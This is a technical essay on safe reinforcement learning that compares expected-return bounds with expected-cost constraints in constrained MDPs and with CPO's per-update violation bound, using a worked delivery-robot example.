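# Constraint-violation and risk-sensitive guarantees in reinforcement learning as alternatives to expected-return bounds

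## What an expected-return bound promises and what it leaves open

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Theoretical work in the field often ends in a bound on expected return, which is a proof that the trained program earns nearly as much reward, on average, as the best possible program. Such a bound limits harm only indirectly, through whatever penalty the reward assigns to it, so a program can satisfy the bound and still occasionally injure someone. Researchers have therefore proposed guarantees that limit harm directly, by bounding its expected amount, its probability, or the severity of the worst outcomes. How much these guarantees add depends on how much protection an expected-return bound already gives, which ranges from none to a fair amount.

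### Policies, return and value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent (the learning program, or the robot it controls) observes a state, such as its position on a map, and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The new state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training is the search for a good policy.

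The return is the total reward of one run. A task of known length can do without discounting, but in long or endless tasks researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, and it favors policies that reach their goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. We can also interpret 1−γ as the probability that the run ends at the next step, so γ = 0.99 means a horizon of about 100 steps.

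The same policy earns different returns on different runs because of chance. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, the average over all the runs that could follow. Averaging this value over starting states gives a single score for the policy, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) writes as J(π).

### Near-optimality

Let π* be a policy with the highest possible score. A near-optimality guarantee for a trained policy π is the inequality

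J(π) ≥ J(π*) − ε,

or in words, the policy's expected return lies within ε of the best. Nothing else about π appears in it. Two policies can both satisfy it while going to different places, taking different actions and having very different worst runs.

One standard way to obtain such a guarantee starts from an estimate of the optimal value function, the function that gives each state's value under π*. An agent with an estimate of it can act greedily: in each state it takes the action that looks best when it adds the immediate reward to the discounted estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that small errors in the estimate cannot make such a policy arbitrarily bad. If the estimate is off by at most ε in every state, the greedy policy loses at most

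2γε/(1−γ)

compared with the optimal one, whatever state it starts from.

The proof starts from the state where the greedy policy loses most. Suppose the policy picks action b there, while the optimal action is a. Then b's estimated value must be at least as high as a's. The estimate can overestimate b by at most γε and underestimate a by at most γε, so choosing b over a loses at most 2γε at this step. The agent may then make a mistake of the same size at the next step, discounted by γ, and at the one after that, discounted by γ². The total loss is therefore at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is the stated bound.

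For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound on the loss is 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so every policy satisfies the bound. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.5 would require a value estimate accurate to within about 0.0025 in every state, or one part in 40,000 of the range. The real loss may be much smaller than the bound; *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) restates the theorem and remarks that it is quite likely loose. The theorem is still in use, and *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves a version with the same constant in which a general measure of risk replaces the average over next states.

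Computing ε exactly would require the optimal value function, which the agent lacks. Singh and Yee point out that ε is at most the largest change that one further step of lookahead makes to the estimate, divided by 1−γ. This helps a designer assess the estimate but does not improve it. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that there are no general convergence guarantees for problems too large for a lookup table, and that algorithms can settle on suboptimal policies without any diagnostic sign.

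Even if the guarantee holds with a small, known gap, the policy may still be far from succeeding at the task, as Singh and Yee themselves warned. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 15 steps away, and γ = 0.5. Reaching the goal is then worth about 0.00003, so a policy that never reaches it is within about 0.00003 of optimal. This problem comes from how the designer defined the return, and it can also leave a harmful policy close to optimal.

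### A delivery robot

From here on, ε means the gap in return itself, however it was derived. For example, a delivery robot makes one trip per episode (one complete run), with no discounting. It can take a long route, which returns 99 and harms nobody, or a short route, which returns 100 but on which it hits a person with probability 0.01.

If the reward ignores collisions, the short route earns a higher return, so an optimal policy (ε = 0) must take it on every trip and hits about ten people per thousand trips. Tightening the bound can make the robot less safe, because at ε = 1 it may still take the long route every time, but at ε = 0.1 it must take the short one on at least 90% of trips.

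If each collision reduces the return by 50, the short route's expected return falls to 100 − 0.01 × 50 = 99.5, which is still higher than the other route's 99. The optimal robot therefore still takes the short route and hits people at the same rate as without the penalty. At a penalty of 100, the two routes have the same expected return, so any mixture of them is optimal.

With a penalty of 200 for hitting someone, the short route returns 98 on average and the long route returns 99, so the optimal policy takes the long route and harms no one. A policy within ε = 0.5 of the optimum can still cause harm. A robot that takes the short route half the time earns 98.5 on average, which satisfies the guarantee, but it hits someone on one trip in 200.

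### How much harm a bound allows

The example generalizes. Let B be the expected return of the best policy that harms nobody, and let each harm lower the return by L. Let G be the most by which any policy's expected return can exceed B before subtracting the penalties for harm, so that G measures the maximum gain from risky behavior. Take any policy π whose expected return is within ε of optimal, and let p be its probability of causing harm in a run.

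Its expected return is at most B + G − pL. It is also at least B − ε, since the optimum does no worse than the best harmless policy. Putting the two together gives pL ≤ ε + G, and so

p ≤ (ε + G)/L.

If harm can happen more than once in a run, the same argument bounds the expected number of harms. If no harmless policy exists, one can use the least harmful policy as the reference and add its probability of harm to the right-hand side.

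In the formula, G/L is the rate of harm at which the risky behavior's gain equals its expected penalty under the reward as written. Imperfect optimization adds ε/L to that rate. The table applies the formula to the robot, which has G = 1, and sets ε = 0.5.

| Return lost per collision (L) | Short route's expected return | Exact optimum | Highest collision probability within ε = 0.5 | (ε + G)/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
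| 0 | 100 | short route | 0.01 | no limit |
| 50 | 99.5 | short route | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 98 | long route | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

In the last row, the formula gives a limit of 0.0075, although the robot's collision probability can't exceed 0.005. The two differ because the formula doesn't take into account the short route's collision probability. If that probability were 0.0075, the route's expected return would be 98.5, and the robot could take it on every trip and still meet the guarantee. So someone who knows only ε, G and L can't derive a smaller limit.

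The formula is informative when it gives a limit below the rate of harm one would have expected anyway. At a minimum, L must exceed ε + G, since otherwise the limit on the probability is 1 or more. For the robot, whose collision probability cannot exceed 0.01 on any route, L must exceed 150 for the formula to be informative. An informative limit can still be a poor one, since a limit of 0.0075 allows about one collision every 133 trips.

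### Unpriced, underpriced and rare harm

There are therefore three different ways for a policy to be near-optimal and harmful, and they call for different remedies.

When the reward does not penalize a harm, L is zero and no improvement in training helps. Designers can easily leave out a penalty by accident. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists missing attributes among the common errors of reward design, since an outcome the reward omits has no effect on it. The paper's example is a car rewarded for progress toward its destination but not for passenger comfort, which may learn to accelerate and jerk. Designers can penalize only the harms they think of, and an expected-return bound does not reveal the rest.

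In the 50-point collision, the penalty for harm is too small, and published reward functions for autonomous driving appear to have the same problem. Knox and colleagues were able to score nine of them on two simple trips, one in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. For the other two, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same return (the counterpart of G/L) was still very high. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash 2000 times as often as the paper's estimate for a legally drunk American 16- or 17-year-old and still do at least as well as staying parked. That estimate is rough, but a factor of 2000 leaves a large margin for error. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

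In principle, a large enough penalty for failure can make an optimal policy safe. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, studied systems with deterministic dynamics. They proved that if failure, once unavoidable, always happens within some fixed time, then some finite penalty makes every exactly optimal policy avoid failure wherever it can. Any larger penalty also works, and the policy gives up no more return than safety requires. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) takes a similar approach, treating unsafe states as traps where the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step from then on. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, go further and argue that a better reward is preferable to a separate cost signal, which can be as hard to design as the reward. They allow for randomness and define a safe policy as one that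 minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state. In their four-state example, each step carries a penalty of 1, and a direct move ends in the unsafe state. If the penalty for ending there is 1, the optimal policy always makes that move, but once the penalty exceeds 2, and provided the moves are reliable, it always goes to the goal.

Finding the right penalty is difficult, and so is learning with it. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. Their formula for a sufficient one contains a factor of 1/γ raised to the number of steps that can pass between the moment failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 500 steps, that factor is about 150, so a 200-point collision penalty 500 steps away changes today's return by only 1.3 points. The threshold that Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive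 grows with the longest time a run can take and shrinks with the influence that actions have over safety. They also say both quantities are difficult to estimate from experience, and their practical algorithm instead builds up a penalty from the rewards and value estimates seen so far. Setting an enormous penalty to be safe slows learning.

Knox and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a car facing a realistic collision penalty early in training will learn to stay parked. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car's driving improves. That seems reasonable for training, but the guarantee that matters is the one under the true penalty.

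The formula shows another limit of raising the collision penalty L. With ε = 0.5 and G = 1, L would have to be 1.5 million to lower the robot's permitted collision probability to one in a million, and keeping ε at 0.5 is harder at that scale than when returns are around 100. If training instead reaches a fixed relative accuracy, so that ε is some fraction c of L, then (ε + G)/L equals c + G/L, which never falls below c however large the penalty is.

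In the rare-harm case, the penalty for harm is set correctly and the optimal policy is safe, but the trained policy still causes harm that lowers expected return by no more than ε. With ε = 0.5 and a penalty of L = 200 per collision, a clumsy robot can hit someone on one trip in 400 and still satisfy the bound, even if the collisions earn it no reward.

A small enough ε sometimes closes this gap entirely. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proves that if an agent chooses from a finite set of policies, and the best of them beats every inferior one by at least some margin, then guaranteeing a loss below that margin leaves only optimal policies. A robot that must commit permanently to one route has two policies, with expected returns of 99 for the long route and 98 for the short one, so ε = 0.5 forces it onto the long route. But the margin vanishes if the robot may randomize,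 because a mixture of a good and a bad policy can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. The margin also shrinks as the harm gets rarer. If the short route had a collision probability of 0.006, its expected return would be 98.8, only 0.2 below that of the long route, and ε = 0.5 would permit the short route on every trip.

The alternative is to leave the reward alone and limit harm separately. Achiam and colleagues argue that this is often a more convenient way to specify what one wants, as with a factory robot arm that must learn to assemble a product without hurting the people beside it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole field of safe reinforcement learning as aiming for as much reward as possible subject to safety constraints in training and in use. The constraint may limit expected cost, where cost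 is a separate signal that records unsafe events, or conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. Someone still has to specify what counts as harm, so these limits may miss a harm nobody thought of as easily as a reward does. For specified harms, the question is which of these guarantees rule out behavior that a policy within ε of the best return could still show, and what assumptions, computation and loss of return they require.

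## Limits on expected cost in constrained Markov decision processes

The usual way to limit harm separately from reward is to cap the expected cost, where the cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 the rest of the time. Let C(π) be the expected total cost of a run under policy π, calculated like the expected return J(π) but with costs in place of rewards. The designer also sets a budget d, the largest expected cost they will accept. Training then has to solve this problem:

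maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and describe it as the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget, and a policy is feasible if it stays within every budget.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward ignores collisions, each collision has a cost of 1, and the budget d is 0.005. If the robot takes the short route with probability q, its expected return is 99 + q and its expected cost is 0.01q. The return rises with q, but the budget limits q to 0.5. Under the optimal constrained policy, the robot therefore takes the short route on half of its trips. On average, it earns 99.5 per trip and hits someone on one trip in 200.

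### Solving for visit frequencies

If the transition probabilities are known and there aren't too many states, a designer can solve a CMDP exactly. The trick is to choose visit frequencies instead of action probabilities. For each state s and action a, let x(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking a in s:

x(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

These shares sum to 1. Multiplying each share by the matching reward and adding the results gives (1−γ)J(π), and the same calculation with costs gives (1−γ)C(π). Both sums are linear in x. Neither J nor C is linear in the action probabilities, because changing an early action also changes which states the agent reaches later.

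Not every set of shares is achievable. An agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there, so every state s must satisfy

Σₐ x(s,a) = (1−γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that draws on Altman's book, explains why this condition is also sufficient. Any non-negative x that satisfies it belongs to some policy, and dividing each x(s,a) by the total for its state recovers that policy's action probabilities.

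The CMDP is now a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear, and standard software can solve it. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the method needs a model of the environment and doesn't carry over directly to large problems. It is mainly useful for showing what the solutions look like.

It shows that the best policy may have to randomize. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state. The robot has only two policies of this kind. Always taking the short route breaks the limit, and always taking the long route returns 99, half a point less than the mixture. Little randomness is needed, however. The blog post cites a result from Altman's book that with n constraints, some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar result for problems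 with a countably infinite number of states.

Some designers will not want a machine to decide by coin flip whether to expose someone to a 1% risk. The blog post raises a milder version of this worry, that random choices are hard to explain and make it hard to hold anyone accountable. But ruling out random policies can reduce return by as much as the difference between the best policy and the worst. Even checking whether any non-random policy is feasible is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

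### The price of a unit of cost

We can also turn the constraint into a penalty. Choose a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, and maximize

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, plus a constant. Let g(λ) be the highest value that any policy achieves. It is never below the constrained optimum, because a feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d and the second term therefore doesn't lower its value. The λ that minimizes g(λ) gives the tightest upper bound on the constrained optimum. If that minimum equals the constrained optimum, strong duality holds.

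For the robot, g(λ) = max(100 − 0.01λ, 99) + 0.005λ. It falls from 100 at λ = 0 to 99.5 at λ = 100, then rises. The minimum of 99.5 equals the return of the constrained optimum.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this works for CMDPs in general, as long as rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). Let F(d) be the best return achievable with budget d. Take the best policies for two different budgets and average their visit frequencies. The averaged frequencies belong to a policy whose return and cost are the averages of the other two. So F at the average budget is at least the average of F at the two budgets, which makes F concave. Some straight line therefore touches the graph of F at d and lies on or above it everywhere else, and its slope is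 the price.

The multiplier is thus the rate at which return rises with the budget. The robot's F(d) is 99 + 100d up to d = 0.01, so within that range an extra 0.001 of budget adds 0.1 points. Paternain and colleagues also show that using a neural network sacrifices little, provided that it can approximate any policy closely enough.

The result depends on a single set of transition probabilities that the agent knows or can learn. A more cautious designer might require the limit to hold in the worst case over a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the two optimal values differ under this requirement. The gap closes when the range shrinks to a single environment.

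### What a constraint adds to a penalty

Even though the right penalty achieves the same value as a constraint, the main practical reason to use a constraint is that nobody knows the right penalty in advance. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym*, a set of test environments for safe learning, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine and finds out later how often the car crashes. With a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable crash rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

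The robot's break-even penalty of 100 depends on the short route being one point better and having a collision probability of 0.01. If the true probability were 0.008, the break-even penalty would be 125. A robot trained with a penalty of 100 would then take the short route every time and exceed the budget, while one trained on the constraint would take that route on 62.5% of trips and stay within the budget. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write more generally that no one can compute the correct trade-off from a safety specification before running the algorithm. They add that a fixed trade-off does not address safety during training, and that Achiam and colleagues, among others, had seen both problems in practice.

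Even with the best λ, maximizing the penalized reward may not produce the best policy that stays within the budget. At λ = 100 the robot's two routes are equally good, so always taking the short route is optimal for the penalized reward, though it causes twice as many collisions as the budget allows. At 99.9 the robot always takes the short route, and at 100.1 it never does. No value of λ makes taking each route half the time the only optimal policy. This is typical of finite problems because the graph of F consists of straight segments, and at any budget inside a segment, several policies are optimal for the best λ.

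*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. If both sites have a lower reward than the base, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and violates at least one requirement. If one site has a higher reward than either other location, the agent stays there forever. If all three rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including the right one, so maximizing reward doesn't single it out.

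This also affects the algorithms, which usually raise λ when the cost is over budget and lower it when the cost is under. In 2019 Paternain and colleagues concluded that such methods converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. In the 2021 paper, the same four researchers qualified this, writing that the policy may keep switching between extremes, none of them optimal, and meet the constraint only on average over time. Stopping training at an arbitrary moment can therefore leave the agent with a policy that violates the constraint. A tiny simulation in the blog post showed the same oscillation when λ changed more slowly than the policy, which the post describes as the usual arrangement. When the policy changed more slowly instead, it settled on the right answer.

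The 2021 paper's solution is to keep adjusting λ after training and let the agent's choices depend on it. Once λ has reached about 100, a robot built this way would respond to a collision by taking the long route for up to 199 trips, until λ fell below 100 again. Under the paper's assumptions, the average cost of one endless run meets the budget with probability 1, and the average return comes close to the best possible. But the robot has to keep a record of its past costs.

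Another argument for stated limits is accountability. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a trained model either meets a stated limit or doesn't, and that anyone can see when a designer relaxes it. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. They compared the two approaches on a classification task (not reinforcement learning) that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. None of 20 penalty values, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average to 70%. With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes did. The penalty that came closest while satisfying the requirement gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the adjustable multiplier. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked, so I'd read this as evidence about how hard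 penalties are to tune, not about what they can achieve in principle.

The opposing view is that a designer who knows how bad a collision is should put that in the reward. This view rests on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. The blog post concludes that problems with limits on expected cost generally don't fit the hypothesis, but this doesn't settle whether anyone should want such a limit.

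In the robot example, a penalty leads to a better policy than a constraint if a collision really is as bad as losing 200 points. The constrained optimum is then worth 99.5 − 0.005 × 200 = 98.5, while the harmless long route is worth 99. The constrained robot uses up its whole budget to gain half a point of return because its reward ignores collisions. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for quantities that people will trade off, and constraints for non-negotiable requirements.

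A designer can also use both a penalty and a budget. With a 200-point penalty in the reward and a budget of 0.005, the long route is optimal, and the budget still limits the damage if the penalty is too small or training doesn't reach the optimum.

Critics also object that a constraint only moves the problem of specifying what people want, since a cost function can omit a harm just as a reward function can. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn costs from human data, as they do with rewards. They conjecture that costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

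### What the limit implies about harm

Suppose a run can fail at most once, failure has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting. The total cost is then 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected cost equals the probability of failure, as *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) proves. Limiting the expected cost to d therefore limits the probability of failure to d.

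The corresponding limit from an expected-return bound was (ε + G)/L, which depends on the policy's shortfall in return, the gain from risky behavior and the penalty for harm. The limit from a cost constraint depends on none of these. Any robot with a feasible policy hits someone on at most one trip in 200, even if its reward ignores collisions and it is terrible at making deliveries. An expected-return bound with ε = 0.5 and a 200-point penalty gave the robot the same limit only because of the short route's particular gain and collision probability.

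If unsafe events can happen repeatedly, the probability of at least one is no greater than their expected number. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to relate different kinds of safety constraint. Limiting the undiscounted expected number of violations to 0.005 therefore keeps at least 99.5% of runs free of them.

For costs of varying size, we can use Markov's inequality. Runs that cost at least x contribute at least x · P(cost ≥ x) to the average, and if costs are never negative, the other runs can't bring the average down below that. Hence

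P(cost ≥ x) ≤ C(π)/x ≤ d/x.

With an expected-cost budget of 5, Markov's inequality implies that at most 10% of runs can cost 50 or more, and at most 1% can cost 500 or more. It gives no information about thresholds at or below the budget. The bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the policy, because a policy that costs 50 on a tenth of its runs and nothing on the rest has an expected cost of exactly 5.

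The assumption that costs are non-negative is essential. If costs can be negative, they can offset dangerous runs in the average. For example, a policy with a cost of 100 in half its runs and −100 in the other half has an expected cost of zero, so it meets any non-negative budget despite the high-cost runs.

### Errors in meeting the limit

A learning algorithm has to estimate costs from limited data, so its policy may slightly exceed the cost budget d. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) distinguish two guarantees in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. Both ensure, with high probability over the randomness of training, that the return is within ε of the constrained optimum. Relaxed feasibility allows an expected cost of up to d + ε, while strict feasibility limits it to d.

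Under relaxed feasibility, d + ε replaces d in every statement about harm. The probability of a single failure is at most d + ε, and Markov's inequality becomes P(cost ≥ x) ≤ (d + ε)/x. The added ε matters most when the budget is small. An ε of 0.5 is a modest error in a return of about 100, but adding it to the robot's budget of 0.005 gives a limit of 0.505, which is useless. Lowering the limit to 0.0055 requires ε = 0.0005. The number of training episodes in Liu and colleagues' result grows with 1/ε², so reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.0005 takes about a million times as many episodes.

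Training also has a probability δ of failing to deliver its guarantee. If we assume the policy always fails in those cases, the overall probability of failure is at most d + ε + δ. Reducing δ takes little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

To guarantee strict feasibility, an algorithm can aim for a slightly smaller budget than the real one, leaving room for error. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) uses a margin of ε(1−γ)ζ/20, where the slack ζ is the difference between the budget and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. With ε = 1, γ = 0.99 and ζ = 1, the margin is only 0.0005.

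Estimating costs accurately enough for so small a margin takes a lot of data. For problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Liu and colleagues' algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility, which matches the known minimum for learning without constraints. Strict feasibility takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the slack between the budget and the lowest achievable cost. That is (H/ζ)² times as many, or 10,000 times for 100-step episodes and a slack of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number grows without limit as the slack approaches zero, so this result gives no guarantee for a budget of zero when costs can't be negative.

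### Harm that fits within the budget

A limit on discounted cost can permit harm that comes late in a run. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step t adds 0.99ᵗ to the discounted cost, an amount that drops below 0.005 at step 528. A policy that is certain to fail at step 528 or later therefore satisfies a budget of d = 0.005. The same budget limits the probability of failing by step t to d/γᵗ, which rises from about 1.4% at step 100 to 10% at step 300 and 76% at step 500.

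If each run actually has a 1% chance of ending at every step, the discounted cost is the probability of failing before the run ends, and the limit applies directly to that probability. Otherwise, designers can leave the cost undiscounted when runs have a fixed length, or give it a discount factor closer to 1. But if reward and cost have different discount factors, they no longer combine into a single penalized reward with one discount factor, which standard Lagrangian methods rely on.

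The limit also averages over starting states. Suppose that 99% of the robot's trips start on quiet streets, where it never hits anyone, and 1% start outside a school, where it hits someone half the time. Its overall collision probability is 0.005, which exactly meets the limit. In a language model, very safe answers to some prompts can likewise offset harmful answers to others. If the mix of starting points changes after training, a policy that met the limit may exceed it. A designer can set a separate limit for trips that start near schools, and stricter formulations apply the limit in every state or after every possible history.

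Finally, an expected-cost limit treats frequent mild harm and rare severe harm alike when their expected costs are equal. If a scrape costs 1 and a death costs 1,000, a budget of 1 per trip allows either a scrape on every trip or a death on one trip in a thousand. Raising the cost of a death to 100,000 would lower the permitted rate to one in 100,000, but the designer would again be choosing weights, this time between different kinds of harm. Separate budgets for scrapes and deaths avoid that choice, but they don't help when severity varies continuously, as with impact speed, because a budget on the average still allows a few terrible runs among many harmless ones.

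## The worst-case violation bound of Constrained Policy Optimization

A neural-network policy is trained through hundreds of small updates. If a robot learns on real streets, its intermediate policies can hit people too, and a limit on the final policy's expected cost does not prevent this. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the cost budget d during training, and they proved a bound on how far over budget a single update can go. With ordinary settings, however, the bound on the overrun is larger than any cost the agent could incur, so support for CPO comes mostly from experiments.

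### Predicting a new policy's cost

Before each update, the algorithm has to predict the cost of a candidate policy π′ using only data from the current policy π. Let J_C(π) be the expected discounted cost of π, which the previous section called C(π). The cost advantage A_C(s,a) is how much higher the expected cost is from state s if the agent takes action a and then follows π, compared with following π from s onwards. Let Ā(s) be the average of A_C(s,a) over the actions that π′ would take in s.

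Finally, let x_π(s) be the discounted share of time that π spends in s. The difference in cost between the two policies is then exactly

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σₛ x_π′(s) Ā(s).

This follows from summing the discounted advantages of the actions in one run of π′. Each advantage is the cost of that step plus the change in expected future cost under π. These expected future costs cancel from one step to the next, except for the one at the start. The sum is therefore the cost of the run minus the expected cost under π from the same starting state.

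CPO can't use the identity directly because it has no data on x_π′, the new policy's share of time in each state. It therefore replaces x_π′ with x_π, the old policy's share, to get a surrogate that it can estimate from existing runs.

The surrogate can underestimate a new policy's expected cost. Suppose a delivery robot turns into an alley on 10% of its trips and drives fast on 10% of those visits, incurring a cost of 1 each time. Its expected cost is 0.01 per trip. A new policy raises both probabilities to 20%, which raises the expected cost to 0.04. The surrogate adds 0.01 for the extra visits at the old rate of fast driving and 0.01 for the extra fast driving at the old rate of visits, so it predicts 0.03. It omits the 0.01 that comes from extra fast driving on the extra visits. With a budget of 0.03, the update satisfies the surrogate constraint, but the new policy exceeds the budget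 by a third.

If both probabilities rise only to 15%, the true cost is 0.0225 and the prediction is 0.02. Halving the change cuts the error to a quarter. The prediction is therefore much more accurate for small updates, and CPO's guarantee depends on keeping updates small.

### Bounding the prediction error

The error has two sources: how differently the two policies spread their time over the states, and how much the new policy's actions matter in those states. Achiam and colleagues measure the second by

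ε_C = maxₛ |Ā(s)|,

the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. For the first, they start from the total variation distance between the policies in a state,

D_TV(s) = ½ Σₐ |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|,

which is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions. They prove that the sum of |x_π′(s) − x_π(s)| over all states is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average of D_TV over the states that π visits. A different choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state by no more than it changed the probabilities of the actions, but the effect can last for the rest of the run, and the factor 1/(1−γ) allows for that.

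Multiplying this by ε_C, and by the 1/(1−γ) in the identity, gives the bound:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ surrogate + (2γε_C/(1−γ)²) · average D_TV.

The same argument with rewards in place of costs gives a lower bound on the change in return.

Training algorithms usually limit a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in each state is the sum over actions of π′(a|s) ln(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)). Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures: D_TV is at most √(D_KL/2). An average of square roots is also at most the square root of the average. So if the KL divergence averages at most δ over the states that π visits, D_TV averages at most √(δ/2). (This δ is a step size and has nothing to do with the failure probability δ of the previous section.)

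### The two propositions

The set of policies within an average KL divergence of δ from the current one is called the trust region. An earlier algorithm without constraints, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), moves at each update to the policy in this region with the highest surrogate for return. Proposition 1 of Achiam and colleagues limits the damage such an update can do:

J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π_k) − √(2δ)·γ·ε_R/(1−γ)²,

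where π_k and π_{k+1} are the policies before and after the update, and ε_R is the counterpart of ε_C for reward. Keeping π_k would give a surrogate of exactly zero, so the best policy in the region has a surrogate of at least zero. Any loss must then come from the surrogate's error.

CPO adds one requirement to this update. The current policy's cost plus the surrogate change in cost must not exceed the budget d. Proposition 2 follows in the same way:

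J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)².

The predicted cost is within the budget, so the true cost can exceed the budget only because of prediction error. The second term on the right is the slack, the largest overrun the theorem allows. The slack is measured from the budget d, not from the previous policy's cost, so overruns can't accumulate from one update to the next.

Both propositions assume that the algorithm uses exact costs and advantages and solves the update problem exactly. Proposition 2 also assumes that a solution exists. If π_k is far over budget, there may be no policy in the trust region with a low enough predicted cost. "Constrained Policy Optimization" states that CPO inherits Proposition 1, but the proof requires π_k to be an allowed choice in the update problem, and CPO's cost constraint allows π_k only if it is within the budget.

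Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update, which adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the budget and subtracts the corresponding error from the predicted return. If the initial policy is within budget, every later policy would stay within budget and earn at least as much return as the one before. They did not adopt this update because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1.

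### How large the slack is

For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 1, the slack is √0.02 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost of a run can't exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound.

| γ | δ | ε_C | Slack | Largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 12.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0007 | 1 | 100 |
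| 0.99 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 1 | 5,600 | 200 |

The last row uses the discount factor and step size from the 2017 experiments, where the budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10. The slack would exceed a budget of 10 unless ε_C were below 0.002.

Taking smaller steps is one way to reduce the slack. The slack is proportional to √δ, so cutting it from 1,400 to 1 requires a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which makes the limit on the average change in action probabilities 1,400 times tighter. Training that used to take 300 updates might then need about 420,000. A budget as small as the delivery robot's 0.005 would require even smaller steps. With ε_C = 1, keeping the slack to a tenth of that budget, or 0.0005, requires a δ near 10⁻¹⁵.

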